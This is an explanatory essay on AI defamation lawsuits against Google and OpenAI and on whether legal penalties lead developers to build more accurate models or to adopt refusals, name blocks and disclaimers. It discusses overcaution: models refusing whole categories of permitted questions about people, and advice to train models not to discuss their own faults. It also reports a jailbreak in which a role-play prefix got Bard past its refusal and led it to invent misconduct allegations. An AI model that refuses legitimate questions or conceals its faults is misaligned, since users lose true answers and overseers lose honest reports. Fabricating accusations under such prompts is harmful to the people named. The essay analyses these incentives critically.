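# Does legal pressure over AI falsehoods produce honest models, or refusals and patches?

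## The question, and the law and technology behind it

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or company that reaches someone else and damages the subject's reputation. Since 2023, people and companies have brought defamation claims against AI developers over statements about them in chatbot responses and AI search summaries. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to end one such suit early. In June 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported a German decision over AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Claims like these give developers a reason to change their systems, but the changes may not make the systems more truthful, because several easier ones would also stop the claims.

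In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled a concert by the well-known Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because its leaders had read online, falsely, that he had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring. The accusation came from an AI-generated summary in Google's search results, which also said he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac later learned that the material came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname (The Canadian Press, *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, 2025). He sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 but dropped the suit on 29 July (Powless, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, 2026), so no court decided whether Google was liable.

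A developer in Google's position has roughly four options. It can make the system more accurate, so that it doesn't confuse two men with the same surname. It can make the system admit doubt when the evidence about a person is thin or mixed. It can make the system refuse all questions about criminal records. Or it can add a rule outside the model that blocks any answer containing "Ashley MacIsaac". Each would remove the false accusation. The name block protects only one man and also hides everything true about him. Refusing all questions about criminal records protects everyone, but it withholds correct answers along with wrong ones. Both are much easier to build than a system that can tell the two men apart.

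### What a claimant has to prove

Most writing on AI defamation concerns US law. EFF's *Defamation*, a page in the American digital-rights group's legal guide, lists the usual elements: a false and defamatory statement about someone else; publication to a third party without a legal privilege, such as the one that covers statements in court; fault on the publisher's part; and either actual harm or a kind of statement that the law treats as harmful in itself. A statement counts as published if even one person other than the victim reads it, and several people read the one about MacIsaac.

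A defamation claim requires a statement. A system that declines to answer hasn't made one, so refusing reduces the developer's exposure (the probability of legal claims times their cost) to almost nothing for that question. Defamation law doesn't penalize withholding a true answer.

Hedging a claim about someone carries more legal risk than saying nothing. According to CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)*, a chapter of an online casebook, the test is the impression the words would naturally leave on average readers, and even an opinion can be defamatory if it implies undisclosed facts. "He may have a conviction for assault" could do nearly as much damage as the same claim without "may". Some developers attach the same warning to every answer, a practice known as uniform hedging. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models*, a post on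 his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that a general notice of possible error does not free a company from libel claims. Users who accept the terms of service can at most waive their own rights, and the person defamed by the answer never agreed to those terms. Courts may be more lenient. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that a US decision gave weight to disclaimers, but leaves open whether courts will continue to do so as people come to trust these systems more.

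Fault is the difficult element to apply to AI output, since nobody at the company wrote the sentence. Until 1964, American states could impose strict liability, under which a speaker who had taken every care could still owe damages. The Supreme Court then began to set constitutional limits, and today claimants must prove some fault in nearly all cases. The degree of fault depends mainly on who the claimant is. A private person who can show real loss may need to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, as Volokh explained in a 2025 interview with Lawfare. The term does not refer to spite. An American court might well have treated an award-winning musician like MacIsaac as a public figure.

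English law stayed closer to the old rule. According to the reputation consultancy Digitalis, intention does not matter, so a publisher cannot defend itself by saying it did not realise the content was untrue. The claimant must instead show serious harm to reputation, and Tedone thinks a claim could fail on that ground if the only person who read the falsehood did not believe it.

For an AI developer, negligence concerns how the company designed and ran its system. Volokh compares the company to a manufacturer whose badly designed product injures someone, as the torts scholar John Goldberg recounts in a review for the legal-scholarship site Jotwell. On this view, a private person might win without ever having warned the company. Actual malice instead concerns what the company knew about a particular statement. Volokh thinks it "highly unlikely" that a company will know, while designing a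 program, that the program will defame some particular person, so a public figure who has never complained has very little basis for a claim.

Notice, meaning a complaint that tells the developer its system is making a particular false statement, changes that. Volokh explains its effect in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. A man points out that a chatbot attributes to newspapers quotations they never printed, and that no record exists of the prosecution it describes. Somebody at the company can check both points in minutes. If the company then lets the program keep making the claim, it does so knowingly or recklessly. Volokh cites a Supreme Court case that a newspaper lost after nobody at the paper bothered to listen to tapes that might have cleared the man it accused.

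His remedy is a program that checks the model's output against a list of assertions known to be false. He concedes that it would block some harmless mentions of the person and miss some rewordings of the libel. But he argues that taking reasonable steps of this kind should be both necessary and sufficient to avoid liability for knowing defamation. If courts agree, a patch (a fix that stops the disputed statement but leaves its cause in place) would be a complete defense to a public figure's claim, and the developer would have no reason to find out why its model invented the prosecution. A negligence claim could still address the cause, but only some claimants qualify to bring one.

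Notice also matters in England, but more narrowly. Under section 5 of the *Defamation Act 2013*, a website operator has a defence for statements that others posted, but can lose it by mishandling a notice of complaint when the claimant cannot identify the poster. This defence suits forums better than chatbots. AI publishers lack the protection that mere hosts have, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025).

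American developers must also consider Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for content that somebody else provides. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) expect it to leave most generated text unprotected because the system composes something new, though a system that only quotes its sources word for word would have a better claim. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Henderson points out that the more a company shapes its model's output, the weaker its case for immunity, so the law could give companies a reason not to work on safety. That reason exists only while developers think they might get immunity, because if courts deny it to all generated text, they gain nothing by avoiding safety work.

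### How a model comes to accuse someone

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. To answer a question, it computes a probability for each possible next word or fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, and this basic process doesn't include looking anything up.

Henderson and colleagues trace false accusations to this procedure. A model fresh from its first round of training generally does not decline questions. If asked what Person A was accused of, it will most likely respond with an accusation. The training text contains the real accusation against Richard Nixon many times, but for a person who rarely appears there, the model completes the pattern with whatever is statistically close. ChatGPT 3.5 falsely reported that Lemley, one of the article's three authors, was liable for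 misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he had written academic articles about trade secrets. Plausible but false statements like this are called hallucinations. They read exactly like true ones and may include invented quotations from invented articles in real publications.

The MacIsaac error had a different cause. The system attached real articles to the wrong man, so checking the summary against its sources might well have missed the mistake.

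Developers can intervene at several points, and the earliest is training. After the first round, they usually train the model further on example answers written by people, then have people rate its outputs and adjust it towards the ones that score well (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This can teach a model to be more factual, but it can equally teach it to decline to answer or to be nice. Henderson and colleagues warn that a company afraid of defamation suits could tune its model to produce only positive content, because such content defames nobody and software detects a favourable tone far more reliably than truth.

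They also found that a trained refusal can be easy to bypass. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard declined to answer when asked what Peter Henderson of Stanford was accused of. When the same question began with "Be a great private investigator", Bard produced detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct, including made-up quotations from him. Training had changed when the model answered without removing the falsehoods it would produce when it did.

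Instructions take less work than retraining because the developer only has to put text ahead of the user's question. In one study that Henderson and colleagues cite, adding "Answer according to Wikipedia" to the prompt made the model's answers more factual. But this method is fragile, because other words in the same prompt can have the opposite effect.

With retrieval, the system first runs a search and gives the model the pages it finds, and the model writes its answer from them. This makes invention less common but doesn't eliminate it. A 2023 audit of AI search engines, also cited by Henderson and colleagues, found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of generated sentences. Those products are long out of date, but the MacIsaac summary is from December 2025, and its error came from matching pages to the wrong person.

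The output filter comes last. It is a separate program that checks the finished text and removes or replaces some of it. Filters work well on things they can recognize from the wording alone, such as slurs or names, but wording doesn't show whether a statement is false. Automated fact-checking has to gather sources, judge which to trust and compare them with the claim, and in 2023 its results were still mixed. A company in a hurry will therefore find it much easier to filter out a name than to detect a false statement.

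### Accuracy, calibration, abstention and honesty

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing, and a developer can improve one while leaving another where it was.

- **Accuracy** is how often a model's statements are true.
- **Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. Of the claims that a calibrated model marks as 80% certain, about 80% are correct.
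- **Abstention** is declining to answer because the model does not know. Refusal is declining because of a rule about the topic or the person, whatever the model knows. To the user the two can look identical.
- **Honesty** is saying what the model internally represents as true, and not more confidently than it is represented.

An example with invented numbers shows how honesty differs from accuracy and from legal risk. Someone asks two systems whether each of 100 local musicians has a criminal record. The first refuses every question. It makes no false claims, but its refusals give no evidence about its honesty, because it asserts nothing that a tester could compare with its internal state. The second answers every question and gets 95 right. In the other five cases, it has merged the musician with a namesake, and its answer matches that mistaken internal record. All 100 answers are therefore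 honest, though five are wrong. Those five musicians may have a claim against the second system's developer, while nobody has one against the first's.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by producing output that is worse than its internal state would allow. Henderson and colleagues describe research in which that state held some information about whether an output was true, even when the output was false. The researchers used this information to double one model's score on a truthfulness test, though only to 65%. This is a single result on an early model, but it suggests that researchers can measure the difference between honesty and accuracy.

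Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training described above, made GPT-4's calibration worse, according to OpenAI's own report, which Henderson and colleagues cite. Stated confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy in another 2023 study, where models prompted to answer with 100% certainty were less accurate than at any other level tested except 0%. A developer that responds to lawsuits by adding phrases of doubt has therefore not shown that those phrases appear where the model is more likely to be wrong.

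### Three questions to test

Whether legal pressure produces honest models is too broad to test as it stands. It divides into three narrower questions.

A fair test of whether legal pressure reduces falsehoods needs a comparison with another developer, country or kind of statement that faced less legal risk over the same months. Counting false statements about people before and after a lawsuit is not enough, because models also change for other reasons. For example, ChatGPT 3.5 produced a false report about Lemley that was absent from GPT-4, when the first American suits had barely begun.

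A fall in false statements can come from better answers or from fewer answers. Henderson and colleagues, three law and computer science scholars, suggest that GPT-4 may have stopped producing false accusations about them because it had become better at recognising what to decline, which would not mean it knew more about them. A tester therefore has to record how many questions the system answered, how many it got right, and why it declined the rest.

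*Does the improvement reach statements nobody sues over?* The answer depends on generalisation, which means that a trained behaviour carries over to cases outside the training. After MacIsaac went public, a search for his name alone stopped returning an AI-generated biography. But a search for his name and a town connected to the other man still returned a summary with the words "convicted of sexual assault", according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). Later, that summary disappeared too. Google told the newspaper that it uses such examples to improve its systems, but did not say what it had changed. Two quick removals and a real repair would look the same to anyone searching for MacIsaac. Telling them apart would require searches for other people who share a surname with a convicted criminal and have never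 complained to Google.

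## What courts have penalised, and what they have excused

Court decisions could help AI developers work out which precautions would have saved defendants money, but there are few decisions so far. In Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, Volokh counted nine such claims in US courts up to that point. Of the four American cases discussed here, only *Walters v. OpenAI* has produced a judgment based on evidence. In *Starbuck v. Google* and *Keene v. Google*, judges have refused to throw the claims out, which means only that the claimants could win if their allegations turn out to be true. The ruling in the fourth case, a Minnesota solar company's suit against Google, concerns which court should hear it. A German court has ordered Google to stop making particular statements.

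### Warnings and effort in *Walters v. OpenAI*

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he gave it a link to the complaint instead, ChatGPT responded that it had no internet connection and could not read it. Riehl kept asking, and ChatGPT eventually produced a false summary, in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl knew within an hour and a half that this was wrong.

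Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, an account of the decision by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, gives three reasons, one of which was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, lists four circumstances that mattered here: ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the document, OpenAI's terms of use warned of inaccuracies, Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, and he quickly saw that the summary was invented. OpenAI controlled only the warnings, and a developer can't count on the next false accusation reaching somebody who already has the correct document.

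The two warnings also differ in kind. The terms of use apply to every answer, true or false, while the message about the link was specific and correct, because the system did not have the document. If ChatGPT had kept giving that answer, there would have been no accusation and no lawsuit. After repeated requests, it invented the contents instead, and the court still counted the earlier answer in OpenAI's favour. This part of the decision gives a developer a reason to make its system state what it cannot do, but less reason to make sure its later answers are consistent with that.

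The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault. To prove negligence, Walters had to show that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable publisher of typical skill would have taken in its position, but he offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company leads the industry in trying to reduce this kind of error. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent things was itself negligent, but the judge rejected this because it would amount to strict liability. The judge also treated Walters as a public figure, at least on the subject of gun rights. He therefore had to prove actual malice, which he could hardly do after failing to show negligence. According to *Defamation in the AI Age*, an analysis by another law firm, Haynes Boone, the court thought that OpenAI's "great lengths to reduce hallucination" and its extensive warnings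 ruled out any finding of knowing or reckless falsehood.

This finding is the clearest legal reward for working on accuracy in these decisions, because money spent on reducing hallucination becomes evidence of care. But it rewards effort and compares a company with other developers, so a company can lead the industry even if every product, including its own, still invents accusations. The finding also depended a lot on how little evidence Walters brought. A claimant with his own expert could ask why ChatGPT could describe a document after reporting that it couldn't open it, and whether a simple check would have prevented that.

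Finally, Walters admitted that the output had done him no harm. He had also never asked OpenAI to correct it, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can collect punitive damages. So the decision offers no guidance on a developer that ignores a complaint.

### Warnings on search results

Google has tried to extend the argument about warnings to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries it shows with search results. According to Mealey's in *Google* (2026), the company argued in a January 2026 brief that ordinary users would not believe the summaries convey facts, because they come with disclaimers.

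The claimant in that case is James Keene, an author and television producer. He pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In return for a pardon, he agreed to work as a prison informant for the FBI and gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May and June 2025, AI Overviews included the false statement that he was serving life without parole, in one version for the murders of three women. The system may have mixed up details about him and Hall. Each summary cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements.

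Judge Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let most of the claim proceed on 14 September 2026. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. Google says every AI Overview carries a notice that it "may include mistakes". Keene says his lawyers saw no such notice in test searches. Durkin left this factual dispute for a later stage and analysed the claim as though there had been no disclaimer.

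Durkin rejected, at least for this stage, Google's argument that users could click through to Wikipedia and see the error. He found nothing in Google's cases to show that a link to a correct source cures a false statement, and he thought many ordinary users would have no reason to look. In his view the citations hurt Google's argument, because a factual sentence with a source attached looks like a summary of verifiable facts. *Walters* didn't help Google either. Riehl had asked a chatbot for a piece of work and received several signs that the result was unreliable, whereas somebody who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact.

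A developer could respond to the point about citations by checking that the cited page supports the statement, which should have caught the claims about a life sentence. Or it could remove the citations to make the summary look less authoritative, which would leave readers with no easy way to check it. Durkin's reasoning gives a lawyer grounds to recommend either.

The regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), had already rejected a similar argument in May. Google's lawyers had argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI output blindly and can compare it with the links. Two related publishers wanted an injunction over AI Overviews. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of one publisher's online shop. The AI Overview for that search began with "yes" and described subscription traps, unreachable phone lines and frequent changes of name.

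The judges answered that people remain responsible for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, because many people read only the front page. The summary made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges also objected that if everyone distrusted the summaries and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claims for it.

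In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware case, Judge Adams (2026) left open what effect disclaimers have. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that Google's AI products invented crimes and accusations about him. Adams declined Google's request to consider its warnings because nothing yet showed what they said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them. In *Walters*, Riehl's disbelief counted in OpenAI's favour, but a Delaware claimant need not show that the reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory.

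Disclaimers are easy to add, so developers will keep using them, and these rulings give developers a reason to display them prominently and record what each user saw. But if Google's notice appears with every AI Overview, it is a form of uniform hedging and doesn't help readers tell which summaries are false. A court that treated such a notice as decisive would remove much of the reason to build anything better. So far only the Georgia court has come close to doing so, and its case also involved a more specific warning and a sceptical reader.

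### What a complaint changes

Both sides in *Starbuck* accept, for now, that the plaintiff is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. A large part of his argument is that he complained.

In December 2023 Starbuck posted on X, tagging Google's chief executive among others, that the company's chatbot Bard had falsely tied him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. Starbuck sent letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025 that reached Google's legal department. His suit concerns 22 later outputs, which he dates from 14 August to 17 October. Google does not contend that any of them is true. The rest of this account comes from Starbuck's complaint, which Adams accepted only to decide, on 24 July 2026, that the case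 could go on.

The accusations vary widely. Many concern sexual misconduct, with details that change from one output to the next. Others involve an ex-wife who does not exist, a false claim of military service, a career in adult films, and a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. Four of the 22 repeat the claim that he was involved in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

An ignored complaint matters because a court cannot observe a defendant's state of mind and has to infer it. Adams listed circumstances that can support a finding of actual malice, such as a fabricated story, a refusal to retract, or evidence that the defendant suspected an error and would not acknowledge it. A court could infer actual malice by Google if the letters identified the same false claims that appear in the suit and reached the people responsible for policing the system's output, and if those people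 could have acted but did nothing while the claims went out to more users. Adams held only that all of this is possible, which is enough in Delaware at this stage. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence.

He may struggle to get it. The judge had not seen the letters and did not know which statements were in them. They can't have quoted outputs that did not yet exist, although they may have listed the same accusations. Google also objected that the letters went to its lawyers rather than to the engineers who run the system. The law requires a claimant to trace knowledge to the individuals responsible for the publication, but Adams would not assume that the legal department falls outside that group. If a later court does assume this, companies could protect themselves by keeping complaints away from their engineers, who are best placed to fix the cause.

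Starbuck also relies on what he calls admissions by the AI. According to these outputs, it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics its executives disliked. Adams let both allegations stand, reasoning that an AI tool might be able to examine its own design and describe it accurately. On technical grounds, this is the weakest part of the opinion. A language model generates text about itself the same way it generates text about anyone else, and nothing in the case so far shows that this one had access to usage records or to Google's intentions. In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), Volokh dismissed such admissions as a red herring. A cautious lawyer might still advise companies to train models not to discuss their own faults, even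 real ones.

Nobody has yet decided how specific a complaint must be. If notice covers only the statement in the complaint, Volokh's proposed filter would be enough. In Starbuck's case, a filter for the riot claim would have stopped four of the 22 outputs. But if a complaint that the system keeps inventing crimes about one man also counts as notice of the next false claim, such a filter would be a poor defence. The developer would have to find out why the system does this or stop it from producing anything about him, and blocking his name would take far less work.

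Keene's case may force a court to choose. He complained to Google on 27 May and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and he says it apologised each time and blamed an AI error. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint he filed in court on 14 October 2026. He alleges that on 15 June 2026, almost a year after the last of his 2025 complaints, an AI Overview again reported that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. He also alleges new descriptions of him as a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" on 27 September, and a summary the next day that gave him a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene says he never sold guns and never faced a weapons charge. Google had not answered these allegations by mid-October.

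If his account is right, Google neither repaired the problem nor patched it for long. The murders are absent from the 2026 statements that Bot Mutiny lists, but the claim of a life sentence returned, and the later summaries mix a real drug case with invented guns. Those milder errors may be harder to sue over. In September, Durkin did not let Keene proceed with a claim over a summary saying he "was convicted of drug trafficking". Keene had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy, though a court later expunged the conviction.

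Keene uses Google's apologies as evidence that the company knew about the errors. A company that admits an error and then fails to fix it gives the other side this kind of evidence. Its lawyers may therefore prefer a reply that admits nothing, even though most complainants would want an honest acknowledgement.

### A corrected answer that did not end the case

The Munich judgment gives the most detailed account of what a developer did after a complaint. On 2 February 2026 the publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal demand by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that email address and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. The publishers told the court that a search on 10 February still returned a text similar in substance. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* also highlights this.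 On 24 February Google asked for more information.

The summary changed at some point before the judgment. The new version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that comes up in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to machine learning. It argued that the old text was no longer available, so there was no risk of repetition and no need for an urgent order.

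The new text was more useful to users than no answer. It distinguished the two firms that the old version had mixed up, and it still gave some information to anyone worried about the dubious company. None of the other cases contains a better response to a complaint. But Google's explanation doesn't show whether the system had become better at telling companies apart in general or only these two.

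The court granted the injunction anyway. Google could have removed the risk of repetition by signing an undertaking, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the statements, but it had not done so. The summaries also varied from search to search, and even on Google's own account, nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce the old statements again. Each breach can now cost Google up to €250,000. Evidence of great efforts against hallucination helped OpenAI in Georgia, but it would not have helped Google here, because this kind of injunction requires no proof of fault.

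The court's reasons for holding Google responsible are more encouraging for accuracy. Under German law, a search engine has to act on ordinary search results only once it has notice of an obvious violation, because it cannot vet the whole web and people could hardly use the internet without it. The judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews, and they also declined to apply an earlier ruling on autocomplete suggestions. Users can search well without the summaries, and Google's system had written its own text, which connected the publishers to other firms although none of the linked pages did. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publishers. Google could have found this out without contacting anyone, by comparing the summary with the linked pages.

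The judges did not decide whether this duty to check exists before anyone complains, because Google had received a complaint and still hadn't checked. Once a complaint arrives, the duty covers more than obvious errors. The judges reasoned that otherwise some victims would have nobody to sue, because the websites the summary drew on never made the accusation and Google would not have to correct a falsehood that took work to detect.

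For several of the damaging claims, Google also had to offer evidence that they were true. It pointed to complaints on review sites, but the court held that reviews by unknown users were not enough. The publishers lost on two smaller points. The claim that they worked with a debt collector was not damaging enough to put that burden on Google, and they had not shown it was false. They also objected to a conclusion that the court thought readers might draw for themselves, which Google did not have to prevent. A lawyer could conclude that a summary is safer when it leaves the damaging inference to the reader.

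Comparing a summary with its sources improves accuracy, and the court came close to prescribing it. The comparison would have caught the invented connection in Munich and the life sentence in *Keene*, though probably not the MacIsaac error. But the injunction creates a different incentive, because a model whose answers vary can become much more accurate and might still repeat a particular sentence. The surest way to avoid the fine is to suppress AI summaries for any search that mentions these publishers. That would also remove the useful note telling readers which company not to confuse them with.

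### No damages so far

As of autumn 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The 2026 rulings in *Starbuck* and *Keene* only let the claims continue and awarded no damages.

*LTL LED v. Google* is the case most likely to show what a company would pay for negligence. LTL LED, a Minnesota solar company also known as Wolf River Electric, sued in March 2025 because an AI Overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. It is seeking more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. As a private company it has to prove only negligence, UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) explains. The court would therefore examine how carefully Google built and tested the product. Unlike Riehl, the readers in this case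 had no reason to know that the statement was false. A federal court sent the case back to the Minnesota state courts in January 2026 because Google had missed a key deadline, The Volokh Conspiracy reported. That ruling did not address whether Google had been careless.

Most American claims end in settlement, according to UK Human Rights Blog, because companies fear that losing one case would bring many more and because even winning is expensive. That may overstate how often they settle, since Volokh had counted few suits and many of those have led to contested rulings. When companies settle, as Meta did with Starbuck, the payment alone gives them no reason to repair the model rather than block a name, and there is no ruling for other developers to follow.

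The table sets out what each decision would encourage if other courts followed it.

| Case | Outcome so far | Conduct it makes cheaper | Conduct it makes dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | OpenAI won on the evidence | Warning users; documenting work to reduce hallucination | Little, for a developer that has received no complaint |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Claim may proceed | Acting on complaints, whether by repair, filter or name block | Leaving a complaint unanswered in the legal department |
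| *Keene v. Google* | Most of the claim may proceed | Checking that cited pages support the text, or dropping citations | Relying on links to correct a false summary |
| *LTL LED v. Google* | Back in state court | Nothing yet; a negligence verdict would favour testing before release | Nothing yet |
| Munich, 26 O 869/26 | Interim injunction against Google | Comparing summaries with their sources; signing an undertaking; suppressing summaries about the complainant | Any return of the banned statements, even after a correction |

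## When a penalty makes it pay to stay silent

Damages, fines and settlements make false accusations cost a developer money. The developer can compare that cost with what it earns from a correct answer to find the level of confidence below which it is better off if its system says nothing. Students make the same calculation in exams that deduct marks for wrong answers but not for blanks.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model answers with probability *p* of being right, it earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. That beats zero only when

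*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With no penalty for errors, guessing is always at least as good as staying silent. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty three times the reward raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty nine times the reward raises it to 90%.

### Exams with no penalty for guessing

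Most of the tests that developers use to compare their models set *k* at zero, so a guess has a small chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is why hallucinations survive the later stages of training, which ought to remove them. When they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but could still rank an honest "I don't know" below an answer containing factual errors.

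*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was more accurate, with 20.6% right against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and declined almost no questions, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. If each correct answer added one point and each error subtracted one, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

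They propose stating the marking scheme, including the penalty for a wrong answer, in the question itself. When both models were told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed nearly every time and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini. Its lower accuracy in the first comparison had come from leaving questions unanswered, not from having less knowledge.

The same researchers tried a simple fix on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, and the system gave an answer only if the two agreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer would therefore adopt this fix if it had to pay for its errors, but not if it advertised its accuracy.

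Lawsuits could therefore supply a penalty that the tests lack, but only for defamatory statements. The ten benchmarks mostly cover science, mathematics, programming and following instructions, so a developer can avoid the penalty with almost no loss in leaderboard scores by having its model refuse questions about people's crimes and keep guessing about everything else.

### Facts that appear only once

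Some facts are much harder for a model than others, even if its training text contains no mistakes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved a lower limit on how often a model will invent arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. No rule predicts these facts, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training text.

Their proof relies on an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate. Imagine a birdwatcher who has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species that appear in the log only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the log is then about 20%. In the same way, the share of training facts that appear exactly once estimates how much of the world's similar text states facts that the model has never seen. A model that predicts text well will produce new statements of this kind about as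 often as real text does. But it can't tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of its new statements are false. In simplified form:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

Miscalibration here refers to the probabilities with which the model generates statements, not the confidence it expresses in words. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that is well calibrated after its first round of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

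Errors concentrate on private people, because a private person may appear in only one obituary or in the minutes of one town meeting. In American law, private people may also need to prove only negligence when they sue.

This result applies to a model before the later training, which can teach the model to abstain, though this makes it somewhat less well calibrated. A defendant therefore can't cite the result as proof that false accusations are unavoidable. Because models can abstain, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The limit also depends on how many wrong answers are possible. In the version that Kalai and colleagues published in 2026, one of the corrections is 2 divided by that number. This is tiny for a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates, and the theorem also bears on open questions such as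 "What was he accused of?" But a yes-or-no question such as "Was he convicted?" has only one wrong answer, so the correction cancels the whole limit.

It also doesn't excuse a summary that contradicts its own sources. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must misreport a document it has been given, because a system that can check the text against the document can discard the mistakes. The false life sentence in *Keene* and the invented links between companies in Munich were errors of this type. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, though, because a model trained on accuracy scores still does better by answering when the search finds nothing conclusive.

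### Adding a lawsuit to the sum

In this example, which uses invented figures, a correct answer about a person's record earns the developer $0.01 in advertising or subscriptions. One false accusation in a million leads to a claim that costs $500,000, including legal fees. A false accusation therefore costs $0.50 on average, 50 times what a correct answer earns, so the developer gains from answering only when the chance of being correct is above a threshold of 50/51, or about 98%.

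| Invented situation | Average cost of a false accusation | *k* | Threshold for answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error costs what a correct answer earns | $0.01 | 1 | 50% |
| One in ten million leads to a claim | $0.05 | 5 | 83% |
| One in a million leads to a claim | $0.50 | 50 | 98% |
| One in ten thousand, after a complaint | $50 | 5,000 | 99.98% |

The last row shows the effect notice can have. Someone who has already complained is watching for the next error and has a stronger case if it comes. At 99.98%, answering is worthwhile only if the system makes no more than one false accusation for every 5,000 correct answers about that person. Hardly any developer could show that its system is that reliable about one individual, so the obvious response would be to block the name.

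A company can also lose by staying silent, because a user who gets no answer may go to a competitor. If each abstention loses half of what a correct answer earns, the threshold falls from 50% to 25% when *k* is 1, but only from 98% to 97% when *k* is 50. Competition can therefore make a system less cautious about ordinary facts, but it has little effect once a lawsuit is possible.

The penalty also depends on the direction of the error. A system that wrongly reports that a convicted man has a clean record may badly mislead an employer, but it defames nobody, so *k* stays near zero for favourable statements. A developer that set its system's behaviour by these penalties would let it reassure people on weak evidence but have it stay silent when it was 95% sure of a conviction.

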